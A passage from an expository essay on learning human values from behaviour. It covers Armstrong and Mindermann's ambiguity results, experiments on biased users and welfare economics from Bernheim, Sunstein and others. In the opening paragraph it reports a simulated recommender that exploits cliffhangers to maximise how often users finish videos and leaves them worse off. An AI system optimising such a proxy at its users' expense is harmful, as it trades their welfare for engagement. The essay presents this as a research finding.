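*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates the loss in a less extreme case. A system recommends one video a day, and whether users watch it to the end depends on both their preferences and their weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that knew both and chose the video users were most likely to finish got them to the end about 77% of the time, but left them at about −2.4 on a scale where doing something else is worth 0. A system that chose the video best suited to their preferences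 left them at about +3, although they finished only 46% of the time. Gorman and Armstrong chose these payoffs, so the simulation is weak evidence of how large the loss would be in practice. But it shows how a system with complete knowledge of people's behaviour can make them worse off by treating whatever they finish as what they want, as the greedy pair does.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

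Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simple explanations does not rule out oddities like the anti-greedy planner, although it does in most sciences. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

One short instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", turns any pair that fits the person's behaviour into the person's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into each degenerate pair: a planner that always follows the policy with a reward of 0, or the greedy planner with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does. So even a sensible pair can be only slightly simpler, measured by the length of its description, than the degenerate pairs.

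The same reasoning applies to a planner and reward function (p, R) and their negation (−p, −R). The planner −p reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what p would do. Given −R, it recovers R and produces the same behaviour as p. The program for (−p, −R) is the program for (p, R) with two minus signs added. Suppose the sensible account is that the woman values her health but gives in to immediate temptation. An almost equally short account is that she wants to be ill but plans against that wish, and so sometimes stays well.

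Both proofs assume that the programming language is "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions above add no more than c bits to the length of a program, for some c that seems small enough. They argue that ordinary languages qualify, since a greedy choice needs little more than a loop and a comparison. But someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, but only because the inventor had picked it out beforehand. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes such languages.

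Even a small difference in length can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. A pair ten bits shorter than its rival is about a thousand times as probable. If the sensible pair happened to be the shortest of all, one might still find it with Occam's razor. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, that the sensible pair is well above the minimum length. They label this claim a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

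One argument is that a sensible pair contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full description of a person's planner must specify how strong this effect is in each case and explain, for example, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because their planners make no errors or make the same error every time. Even for the present-biased planner in the table above, the description must include which benefits come later and how much to discount them.

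This argument shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. The shortest description of a planet's positions over a century is its starting point and the law of gravity, not a list of the positions. Similarly, the shortest program that generates everything a person does might describe some goals and a flawed way of pursuing them. The detail about chocolate and wine would then add no extra complexity, since any program that reproduces her behaviour must get her chocolate purchases right.

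A better argument is that people disagree about how to divide the same behaviour into error and preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate an axiom of expected utility theory. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A rule that picked the shortest explanation would give only one verdict, and people who disagreed with that verdict would want a better reason to accept it than the explanation's length.

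Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument, which they describe as indicative rather than a proof, is that philosophers and economists have searched for a simple rule for centuries without finding one. The conjecture is plausible but open. Even if it is false, the negated pair and the sensible one differ in length by only a few bits, and which is shorter may depend on whether the language is built for maximising rewards or minimising costs.

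Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when the measure also counts running time, the pair with the indifferent planner still has close to the minimum complexity, and so do the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner has access to the program that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function leaves at least one degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but permits mixtures of them. For example, the woman could have an indifferent planner on weekdays and a greedy one at weekends.

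### When the observer does not know the world

Real observers know much less about a person's surroundings than Armstrong and Mindermann assume, so they face a further ambiguity. When a choice looks bad, the person may have misperceived its results, or she may have chosen well in circumstances that the observer has misjudged.

It would help if such mistakes faded with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero as they learn. Even then, an observer can generally learn only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. The assumption is also wrong for anyone with a lasting bias. If the woman has smoked every evening for thirty years, an observer who expects people to outgrow their mistakes will conclude that she wants to smoke.

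*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines biases that never fade. Its simulated user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and correctly updates her beliefs on whatever results she perceives. Each time, she draws a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate. An observer sees her choices but not the results.

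Suppose nicotine patches get the smoker through 80% of evenings and gum gets her through 40%, but she notices only half of her successes. On average, she registers success on 40% of evenings with the patches and 20% with the gum. A second woman notices every success, but for her the patches really work 40% of the time and the gum 20%. If the two women start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to record any given sequence of results. The same record leads to the same beliefs, and therefore to the same probabilities for the next choice. Biechy and colleagues use this argument to prove that the two women's patterns of choice have exactly the same distribution, however long the observer watches.

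In simulations, standard classifiers given up to 800 choices distinguished biased users from unbiased ones with about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. An observer who could also see the real results could tell them apart.

Missing half of one's successes leaves the order of the options unchanged, so an assistant that kept buying patches would serve both women well. Other fixed biases can reverse that order. In one case, Biechy and colleagues simulated a user who recognises only 30% of successes and mistakes 80% of failures for successes. She would register success 40% of the time with the same patches and 60% with the same gum. She would come to favour the gum, exactly as an unbiased person would if gum really were the better choice for them, and an assistant that saw only her choices would keep supplying it.

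Confirmation bias differs because it depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' version, the user perceives every success, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failures for successes. She can get stuck with a poor option permanently. After 1,000 choices among four options, their biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

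The observer can expose this bias by making an option fail on purpose. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches to another option, while a confident biased user explains them away and keeps choosing the same one. When the observer made the user repeat the failing option, it took 16 rounds to classify about 95% of users correctly. When the user chose freely and the option failed each time she picked it, it took 27 rounds.

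The same test cannot distinguish the woman who notices only half of her successes from her unbiased double, because she recognises every failure and forced failures therefore affect both of them in the same way. If a fixed bias sometimes makes a user see failures as successes, forced failures begin to separate the biased user from the unbiased one, but Biechy and colleagues do not establish how well. They also do not settle whether an observer could identify confirmation bias without intervening.

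They acknowledge that their users are simulated and that sixteen failures in a row would drive most real people away, and they think researchers should never fabricate outcomes. The test also depends on the model allowing few explanations for a user's choices. Every user in the model wants successes, so continuing with a failing option can only mean bias. In real life, someone might keep using the gum because she likes the taste. To distinguish her from a biased user, the observer would need to know what she wants, and an intervention only provides more behaviour from which to infer that.

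### Shared judgements about bias

People judge one another's mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people who agree must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. (They also liken the gap to Hume's between "is" and "ought".)

People model each other in very similar ways, and the post *Humans interpreting humans* suggests that a preference learner could use this agreement. Most people would accept, for instance, that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans, and the learner could adopt such beliefs as premises.

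The agreement has limits, though, and behaviour does not show where they are. *Three anchorings: number, attitude and taste* describes three sales of chocolates. In each, one detail differs between two batches, and people pay more for one batch than the other. When the detail is an irrelevant number, the difference in price looks like a bias. When one batch is delicious and the other disgusting, the post predicts that almost everyone would call the difference a preference. When the detail is the vendor's rudeness, it predicts disagreement, since manners have no effect on chocolate but people may reasonably care about them. These are predictions, not survey results, but few readers would want to treat the three sales alike, even though the behaviour has the same form in each.

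### How many examples a learner needs

If people have the missing assumptions, they could pass them on by labelling some examples. Gorman and Armstrong describe this as the minimum, because a system can't learn human values from unlabelled behaviour. Their examples of assumptions include "moral values are more important than taste-based preferences" and the rule that a person shouting insults is probably angry. They think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand, partly because people are unaware of many of their own assumptions. Programmers may add some without noticing whenever they correct an "obvious" error in what a system has learned.

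*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labels are enough for the learner to form rough categories of preference, belief and bias. The learner can then use those categories to interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain far more information about people than anyone could label. Without the labels, these texts are only more behaviour to explain. If the smoker writes in her diary that she wishes she could stop, a learner without a notion of sincerity can always explain the sentence as something a perfectly rational smoker found useful to write.

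In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate. The brain often uses the same machinery for different purposes, and Armstrong thinks anchoring may be more like a taste than like other biases, such as hindsight bias. A learner would then classify the labelled cases correctly but go wrong on cases only slightly different from them. More labels would widen the range of cases it gets right, but it would still go wrong beyond that range. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either, just as a cleverer image classifier can't recover from wrong or ambiguous labels.

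The performance of the language model that Horter and colleagues used as a judge gives some evidence for each scenario. The model had learned from a large body of human writing, but it reliably recognised only some types of bias. The experiment used textbook biases with agreed right answers, which should be the easiest to label. It offers less guidance on a case like the evening cigarette, where people would disagree about the label.

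Sammy Martin, a reader of Armstrong's post, suggests a way to reduce the number of labels a learner needs. The learner could compare what people do with what they approve of, since many biases affect the two differently. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. Where action and approval differ, some bias probably affects at least one of them. The smoker approves of abstaining but smokes, so the comparison would detect the conflict. It would not show whether to correct her action or her approval, and Martin accepts that the learner would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias.

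### Looking inside the mechanism

The theorems concern only behaviour, so they leave open whether inspecting a brain or a program would reveal more. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which it does. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens would beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens.

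Alice makes the same call in both cases, but the programs that produce it differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. Anyone reading the code could tell what Alice wants if the variable named as her chance of winning really represents it. However, programmers can give variables misleading names, and neurons are not labelled.

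*Anchoring vs taste: a model* returns to the chocolates example, with an imaginary buyer who will pay £1 or £3. One part of the buyer describes the situation and another part sets a price. The description includes the presence of nuts but leaves out a film that serves as the anchor and changes the price. The post concludes that the taste for nuts is a preference and the anchoring is a bias, but this conclusion still requires a normative assumption, in effect that preferences concern what the description contains. The post then constructs a second buyer who behaves identically but whose description includes the film, so anchoring is a preference for this buyer. *Humans interpreting humans* calls the second buyer ridiculous, at least as a human being, and most people would probably agree.

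Inspecting the mechanism therefore reduces what a learner has to assume, but some assumptions remain. It may replace many judgements about particular biases with one general rule about which parts of a mechanism contain preferences. The rule works well for nuts and films, but the smoker is a harder test. Suppose a brain scan showed that her craving is part of how she describes the evening to herself, and that it raises the value of a cigarette just as nuts raise the price of chocolate. Under the rule, the craving would then be one of her preferences. Someone who regards addiction as a clear case of error could accept every detail of the scan and still reject the rule.

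## Counting only misunderstandings of the facts

The economist Douglas Bernheim proposes discounting a choice only when the person misunderstood which options she had or what they would lead to. He defers to all her other choices, so his rule does not require deciding whether the smoker's craving is an error. If the smoker thinks filtered cigarettes are harmless, her buying them is poor evidence of what she wants. If she knows the risk and smokes anyway, her choice counts, even if an economist or an engineer disagrees with it.

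This rule is appealing because investigators can apply it by checking facts. They can ask the smoker what she believes about cigarettes and compare her answers with the medical evidence, but it is hard to see what they could measure to show that she likes cigarettes too much. Bernheim openly relies on a prior standard, which is accuracy, and on the premise that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being once we have the facts right. He proposes that economists agree on a few philosophical premises so that evidence can answer the remaining questions.

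### Means and ends

In Bernheim's main example, Norma chooses between two closed boxes. The red one contains apples and the yellow one pears, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow one contains bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box. If she looked inside again, she would take the red one.

Bernheim calls Norma's ranking of the fruit a direct judgement, because it concerns what she cares about for its own sake. He calls her choice of box an indirect judgement, because a box is only a means of getting fruit. He accepts that behavioural economics, the study of how people's choices depart from textbook rationality, casts doubt on many indirect judgements. But he argues that no existing economic research shows anyone making a poor direct judgement. If Norma prefers apples to pears and knows what it is like to eat each, an analyst who would rank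 them differently merely disagrees with her about what makes a life good.

His reasons for siding with Norma in such a disagreement are that it is her life and that she knows how she feels, while other people can only guess.

The example also shows how to avoid a circularity that Bernheim finds in common definitions of a mistake. Economists look for mistakes among the choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. We can establish that Norma was wrong about what was in the yellow box without knowing how she ranks fruit.

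### Why choices do not reveal well-being

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) explains why he gave up on recovering a person's true preferences from the choices that remain once the misinformed ones are removed. He draws on an essay from the same year by Botond Koszegi and Matthew Rabin, who asked what economists can learn about well-being from people's choices if well-being depends on more than the thing chosen.

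An economist who infers a mistake from conflicting choices, such as gum in the morning and cigarettes in the evening, has to assume that well-being depends only on the product and not on the circumstances of the choice. That assumption is hard to test with more choices. Imagine a man who can split a prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. He splits it, because keeping it would make him feel guilty. He might still be happier if someone else handed him the whole prize. Asking whether he would like someone else to decide doesn't help, because if he said yes he would be responsible for the result and feel guilty again. Bernheim writes the man's well-being in a form like this:

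u = f(x) − α × (G − g(x))

Here x is the option he chooses, f(x) is how much he enjoys it, g(x) is how virtuous it is, G is the virtue of the most virtuous option on offer, and α is the strength of his guilt. If α is large enough, he always takes the most virtuous option. The term in brackets is then zero, so his well-being is f(x), but his choices reveal only g and nothing about f.

This man makes no errors, and his choices satisfy all the usual axioms. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity arises because the observer doesn't know the planner, but here the planner is perfect and the observer still cannot tell what would make the man better off. An economist could work this out by assuming that people get the same well-being from an outcome whoever picks it, but Bernheim points out that this assumption rules out the plausible case of someone who is glad to escape responsibility.

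Bernheim also doubts that people have a complete ranking of their options before they choose. At a given moment he may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, with no overall feeling that combines these. He forms an overall judgment only when he has to choose or answer a question, and the weight he gives to each feeling may depend on what comes to mind in that situation. Two well-informed choices can therefore conflict without either being a mistake.

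### Ranking options by choices alone

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel therefore proposed a method that does not require consistent choices. The analyst starts with all the person's choices and removes any that a test gives her reason to distrust. The remaining choices, which she takes to reveal the person's values, form the welfare-relevant domain. She then ranks option x above option y if, within that domain, the person never chooses y when x is available.

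Suppose the smoker understands what she is buying and chooses as follows.

| On offer | Choice in the morning | Choice in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Gum, cigarettes | Gum | Cigarettes |
| Gum, cigars | Gum | Gum |
| Cigarettes, cigars | Cigarettes | Cigarettes |
| Gum, cigarettes, cigars | Gum | Cigarettes |

She never takes cigars when she could have gum or cigarettes, so both rank above cigars. She takes gum over cigarettes in the morning and cigarettes over gum in the evening, so the analyst leaves those two unranked. In Bernheim's own example, someone accepts amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the decision is presented. The analyst concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. Getting it for $2 would be an improvement and paying $6 would be a loss, but the method doesn't determine whether paying $4 would be either.

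The rankings cannot form a cycle if the domain includes a choice from the full set. If gum ranked above cigars, cigars above cigarettes, and cigarettes above gum, each would have something ranked above it, so she could not choose any of them when offered all three.

Removing choices from the domain can only add rankings between options the person still chooses among, because it leaves fewer exceptions to "never". If the analyst dropped every evening choice in the table, gum would rank above cigarettes. The verdict therefore depends mainly on which choices the first step excludes, and an analyst who is too quick to call choices mistakes will reach confident conclusions that the person's choices do not support. A weakness of the second step is that a single exception removes a ranking. If the smoker once picked up a cigar in the dark, thinking it was gum, the analyst would have to discover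 and exclude that choice before concluding that gum is better for the smoker.

### Three ways for a decision to fail

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, set out what the first step should look for. They describe the best choice as the solution to

max u(F(· | x, I)), over all x in X

X is the set of options, and I is the information the person has. F gives the probability that picking option x leads to each consequence she cares about, and u expresses her objectives. A decision can go wrong in three places.

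In a characterization failure, the person has the wrong options or consequences in mind. The smoker may not know that the shop sells gum, or may underestimate the risk of cancer. In a failure of judgement, she applies a different objective, v, instead of u. In a failure of optimization, she has the right options, consequences and objective but does not find or pick the best option. She might look at only two of the six products on the shelf.

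A failure of judgement is easy to define, as v ≠ u, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove one. Their example is the claim that people drink too much sugary soda because they give too little weight to their health. A critic might show that drinkers care about health but don't think about it when they buy, that they have false beliefs about the risk, or that they don't realise how much the illnesses would shorten and worsen their lives. All of these are failures to understand the consequences. If a drinker fully understands them and still thinks the soda is worth it, the critic can only repeat facts that the drinker already accepts.

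Failures of judgement may still happen, but this argument shows that anyone who alleges one has to appeal to something other than the facts. Bernheim and colleagues think that overruling a free choice requires better support than that. They also write as though a person had a definite set of objectives, u, which is in tension with Bernheim's doubts about true preferences. This matters little when investigators check only her beliefs.

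They call a choice "improvable" when a planner who had the same information as the person choosing, knew her objectives fully and could optimize perfectly would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible, as when the smoker takes the nearest packet of gum to save effort, even if an assistant that could compare the packets effortlessly would pick a better one. It is often hard to tell whether a shortcut was worth taking, and they can call a choice improvable without deciding that.

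### Three tests for improvable choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with over 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online made 20 choices each. Some of these choices were between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $25 for certain or an 80% chance of $30.

The gamble in this example pays $24 on average. The sure sum was a dollar more than that in half the tasks and a dollar less in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take it half the time. Taking it more than half the time is small-stakes risk aversion. The common ratio effect appears when both chances shrink by the same factor. Here they fell to a fifth of their original values, giving a 20% chance of $25 or a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this should not change anyone's preference, because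 it multiplies the expected utility of each option by the same number (counting the utility of winning nothing as zero). Yet many people who prefer the certain $25 switch to the riskier option when both chances are low. The size of the effect is the percentage-point drop in how often people take the safer option.

Economists have long argued about whether these patterns are errors or tastes. The researchers applied three tests to them:

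- Characterization assessment checks understanding. Subjects filled in a table with the chance and the payment attached to each outcome.
- Decision confidence relies on the subjects' own doubts. They rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100.
- Pattern matching looks for the same behaviour where it can only be an error. In "risk-free" versions of the tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same sum, written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30, so subjects had only to work out which sum was larger.

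| Choices | When subjects filled in the tables | Safe option chosen | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, table correct | Before choosing | 75% | 15 points |
| Gambles, table wrong | Before choosing | 67% | 8 points |
| Gambles, confidence 50 or above | After all choices | 78% | 19 points |
| Gambles, confidence below 50 | After all choices | 43% | −15 points |
| All gambles | After all choices | 76% | 17 points |
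| All risk-free tasks | After all choices | 64% | 14 points |
| Risk-free tasks mistaken for gambles | Before choosing | 71% | 23 points |
| Risk-free tasks not mistaken for gambles | Before choosing | 53% | 4 points |

If misunderstanding caused the two patterns, they should be weaker among people who understood the gambles. They were stronger, so characterization assessment gives no reason to discount either pattern. The other tests conflict. Low confidence was associated with an absence of risk aversion, which would make the bolder choices the ones that could be improved. Pattern matching suggests the opposite, because subjects behaved much the same with risk-free sums as with gambles.

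The risk-free tasks have right answers, so they also provide a check on characterization assessment. Subjects with a correct table took the larger sum 97% of the time, compared with 65% for subjects with an incorrect one. But subjects with a correct table still made about a quarter of all wrong choices. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some people distrusted their own arithmetic and preferred a sum they did not have to calculate. Gambles leave more room for error than a comparison of two sums, so the tables probably miss more mistakes there. The two patterns have therefore passed a test that fails to detect many mistakes.

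Adding the other tests would not fix this. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 more people to explain their doubts. For gambles, only 22% of the reasons people rated most important implied that the choice could be improved, such as not having understood the options. In half of the cases, the most important reason was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who takes an 80% chance of $30 has good reason to feel unsure of the result, even if it is the gamble she wants.

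Pattern matching failed mostly because subjects mistook the risk-free tasks for gambles and applied their own taste for risk. The economist Ryan Oprea, who had used the method to argue that such patterns have little bearing on people's welfare, says misunderstanding is linked to the patterns because inattentive subjects take the same shortcuts everywhere. If he were right, careful subjects should show weaker patterns with real gambles too. A further experiment with 1,200 people presented the tasks in Oprea's way. Subjects who made no errors in a comprehension quiz took the safe option in 81% of simple gambles, while the others did so in 75%. With risk-free sums, the subjects who made no quiz errors took it 49% of the time, about what correct arithmetic would produce.

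The researchers could grade the tests only by assuming that everyone prefers a larger sum to a smaller one. That assumption is safe, but it is still a premise about what people want, and there is no equally safe premise about gambles or cigarettes.

### How much a person has to understand

To test someone's understanding, an investigator has to decide which facts to ask about. Bernheim and colleagues recognize that this is difficult because, for example, some people care about the average payoff of a gamble and others don't. If the investigator leaves the average out, the test will miss misunderstandings among those who care about it, but including it will fault the others for not knowing something irrelevant to them. Similarly, life expectancy figures matter little to a smoker who doesn't mind dying at 75 instead of 85. So the investigator needs some idea of what a person wants before checking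 whether that person understands how to get it.

Telling people a fact and watching whether they change their choices may not show whether they had misunderstood it. Bernheim and colleagues warn that people can respond to an irrelevant statement because they think the experimenter expects it, and can ignore a relevant one because they had already taken it into account.

People can also know the same fact more or less well. The smoker may recite the figures for lung cancer without knowing what it is like to have the disease. Bernheim requires Norma to be familiar enough with each fruit to understand the consequences of eating it, which suggests that knowing a statistic would not be enough. But almost nobody has had lung cancer before deciding whether to smoke. If understanding required first-hand experience, few choices about illness, marriage or children would remain in the welfare-relevant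 domain. Bernheim concedes that some form of paternalism would be unavoidable if defects in reasoning distorted all indirect judgements, but he thinks the research points to problems only in limited areas.

Suppose the smoker sees photographs of diseased lungs and cuts down for a week. She may have learned something from them, in which case her earlier choices were uninformed. Or they may have drawn her attention to something she already understood, and on Bernheim's account her judgement may legitimately vary with what is on her mind. A change in her stated beliefs could show that she learned something. If she gave the same figures before and after, calling the photographs information would imply that she should have been thinking about her lungs all along. That is a judgement about how much attention an illness deserves, as well as about whether her beliefs were accurate.

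### Biases without false beliefs

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, which shares its title with Bernheim's article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) argues that Bernheim defers too much. He proposes a "working presumption" that outsiders should treat people as the best judges of what promotes their own well-being, insofar as they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. This presumption can be overturned if a choice would make someone's life go badly on any plausible view of welfare.

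He argues in part that the line between means and ends depends on how we describe what someone wants. Norma may want an apple, a good snack, a good day, or a good life. If her end is a good life, nearly everything she chooses is a means to it, and a regulator could overrule her on almost any point while claiming to respect her ends. If her end is the apple, the regulator can correct her only about what is in the box. Bernheim's distinction doesn't determine which description to use. The description also matters for the smoker, because if she wants to feel calm, rather than simply wanting a cigarette, she could be wrong about whether cigarettes keep her calm.

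Sunstein also distinguishes knowing what you like now from knowing what you will like later, which Bernheim's appeal to private experience treats as the same. People may move to California expecting to be happier, for example, and turn out to be no happier. Because experience is private, the smoker is an authority on how tonight's cigarette feels, but much less of one on how she will feel with a damaged heart at sixty.

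*What Is a Mistake?* (Bernheim, 2025) discusses Sunstein's position, and Bernheim and colleagues cite that discussion for the point that supposed failures of judgement often turn out to involve consequences that people misunderstood or overlooked. This reply fits several of Sunstein's examples. Jerry Lancaster, who is overweight, orders high-calorie lunches without knowing how many calories they contain. Edward Ullner goes without a mask in a pandemic because he underestimates the danger. Pamela Harston has long thought that she will apply for a tax credit next month, so her procrastination includes a false forecast of her own behaviour. Bernheim can discount all three choices without mentioning bias. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of future happiness when evidence shows that they are wrong.

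The reply works less well for Susan, who buys an ordinary car instead of a hybrid because of present bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hybrid costs $2,000 more and saves $600 a year on fuel for six years. If Susan never worked out the savings, or got them wrong, she misunderstood the consequences. But she may know that she is giving up $3,600 over six years and still prefer to have $2,000 now. Sunstein would call this a mistake unless she had some other reason, such as being short of cash. That judgment requires a standard for how much she should care about the later years. Bernheim's view has no such standard, so it does not count her informed choice as a mistake.

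Sunstein's stricter test therefore catches more bad decisions, but it needs more premises, one for each bias it counts. He is cautious about using it. He describes a professional tennis player who gets little fun out of tennis but wants to find out how good she can become, and he thinks an analyst who looked only at her moods would misjudge her life. He also accepts that most policies inspired by behavioural research correct how people pursue their goals and leave the goals alone, so in practice he and Bernheim would often recommend the same thing.

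How broadly one defines error can still change a policy. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, argues that the case for bans and mandates is stronger when all or most choosers err, and that leaving people alone makes good sense when they differ from one another, know the facts and have no biases. If most smokers know the risks but give too much weight to the present, as Chaloupka and colleagues' estimates suggest they do on average, most err by Sunstein's test but may not err by Bernheim's.

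### The smoker who knows the risks

Suppose the smoker can state the risks correctly and watched her father die of lung cancer. It is hard to say she lacks information about cigarettes, but she may still be wrong about herself. If she smokes each evening because she thinks she will quit tomorrow and one more will do no harm, she is relying on a prediction that has been wrong for years. An analyst could then exclude the evening choices as misinformed. If she chose gum in all the remaining cases, the analyst would infer that she prefers gum to cigarettes.

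If she has no such illusion and expects to smoke tomorrow as well, her evening choices involve no misunderstanding. They stay in the domain along with her morning choices, so gum and cigarettes remain unranked, as in the table of her choices above. Bernheim's rule therefore does not imply that she really wants to smoke. A learner that assumed noisy rationality would dismiss three evenings without a cigarette out of 30 as slips. But in Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, three such evenings, if informed, are enough to keep cigarettes from ranking above abstaining, however many evenings she smokes.

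An assistant that followed the rule would correct any false belief she had and never order cigars in place of gum or cigarettes, but it would not know whether to order the cigarettes. It could follow her latest instruction, which would favour her evening choice, or hold her to the breakfast order, which would favour her morning choice, but her informed choices support both equally. It could learn more by showing her both choices and asking which, if either, she would take back.

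## Counting what the chooser would take back

Asking the smoker which choices she would take back makes her the judge of her own mistakes. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a general test of this kind in 2010. As *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes it, investigators show someone what her choices imply and which principle of rational choice they break. If she then changes her choices, she regards the original ones as irrational, and they count as mistakes. Otherwise they are rational for her, even if an economist would have chosen differently.

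This test covers Bernheim's cases, because Norma would give back the yellow box once she saw the pears. It can also count a choice as a mistake when the chooser misunderstood nothing. A smoker who knows the risks may look at a record of her evenings and say she would undo most of them. The standard is her own endorsement, so nobody else has to decide how much smoking is too much.

### The axioms of choice under risk

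Researchers have tried the test mainly on gambles, where they can state exactly which principle a choice breaks. The principles are the axioms behind expected utility theory and some close relatives. One is transitivity, which rules out preferences that run in a circle. There are five others:

- Stochastic dominance requires a person to take the gamble that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money, and a better chance of reaching some sum.
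- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that, if she picks gamble A from A, B and C, she also picks it when C is missing.
- Independence requires her preference between A and B to survive when an investigator mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.
- Branch independence applies when A and B share a prize with the same probability. Replacing that prize with another one in both gambles must not change her choice.
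- Consistency, in Herweg and colleagues' version, requires her to treat two gambles alike if they offer the same sums with the same probabilities.

People can have reasons to reject these, even if the reasons are hard to see. In an example from Herweg and colleagues, based on earlier work by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, a computer draws one number that determines what both gambles pay.

| Probability | Gamble A pays | Gamble B pays |
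|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Each gamble gives a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and B only 58%. A therefore dominates B, and it pays 36 cents more on average. However, someone who takes A has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that B would have paid €30. If she takes B, the most she can miss out on is €21.

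Suppose the pain of missing out grows with the square of the amount missed. The average squared miss is about 195 for A and 122 for B. If she values a gamble at its average payment minus k times its average squared miss, she prefers B whenever k is above 0.005. When Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people the same choice with smaller stakes, 42% took the dominated gamble. Some of them may have overlooked the dominance, and others may have seen it but cared more about avoiding regret.

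### From Savage to the first revision experiments

The statistician Leonard Savage applied Gilboa's test to himself decades before Gilboa proposed it. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people choosing between two options should ignore any event in which both have the same result. For example, suppose one ticket is drawn from 100. In the first choice, the safe option pays $500,000 whichever ticket is drawn. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2.5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $500,000 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option.

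When Savage first considered this problem, which came from the economist Maurice Allais, he took the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option he takes. When Savage noticed this, he reversed his second answer and concluded, "I have corrected an error". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with that quotation. Allais saw no error, because he thought a person can reasonably refuse to risk a certain fortune yet accept a little more risk when she will probably win nothing anyway.

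In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the dispute in an experiment with 29 people. They showed each person an argument against their choices and then asked them to choose again. Violations of Savage's principle remained common. The sample was too small to settle much, and the money was imaginary.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave people no arguments and instead showed them their own answers. They asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement, then put conflicting answers side by side. For instance, a student might have chosen one way when a gamble appeared as a series of chances and the other way when the same gamble appeared as a single set of probabilities. The students said whether it made sense to answer both questions alike, and could change one answer, both or neither. About half of the prompts showed pairs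 that already agreed, to check whether people change their answers just because they are asked.

Among the 237 students who came back for a second session some weeks later, 46% of prompts about inconsistent pairs led to a revision, compared with 1.9% of prompts about consistent pairs. By the end, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and intransitive cycles from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that reconsidering made the students more cautious or bolder on average, though their estimates were noisy.

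The students broke one axiom, "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", as often at the end as at the beginning. It roughly requires people to ignore what might have happened instead. Someone who cares about missing €30 also considers what might have happened, so this exception fits the idea that people knowingly care about regret.

### Offering the axioms as rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about the axioms directly. They illustrated each one with coloured circles and offered it as a rule for choosing on the subject's behalf. Someone who accepted transitivity and chose blue over orange and orange over green might later receive blue rather than green without being asked. Subjects could decline a rule and choose for themselves. To check whether people would accept whatever rule they were offered, the researchers included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would give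 this person green, and some meaningless rules.

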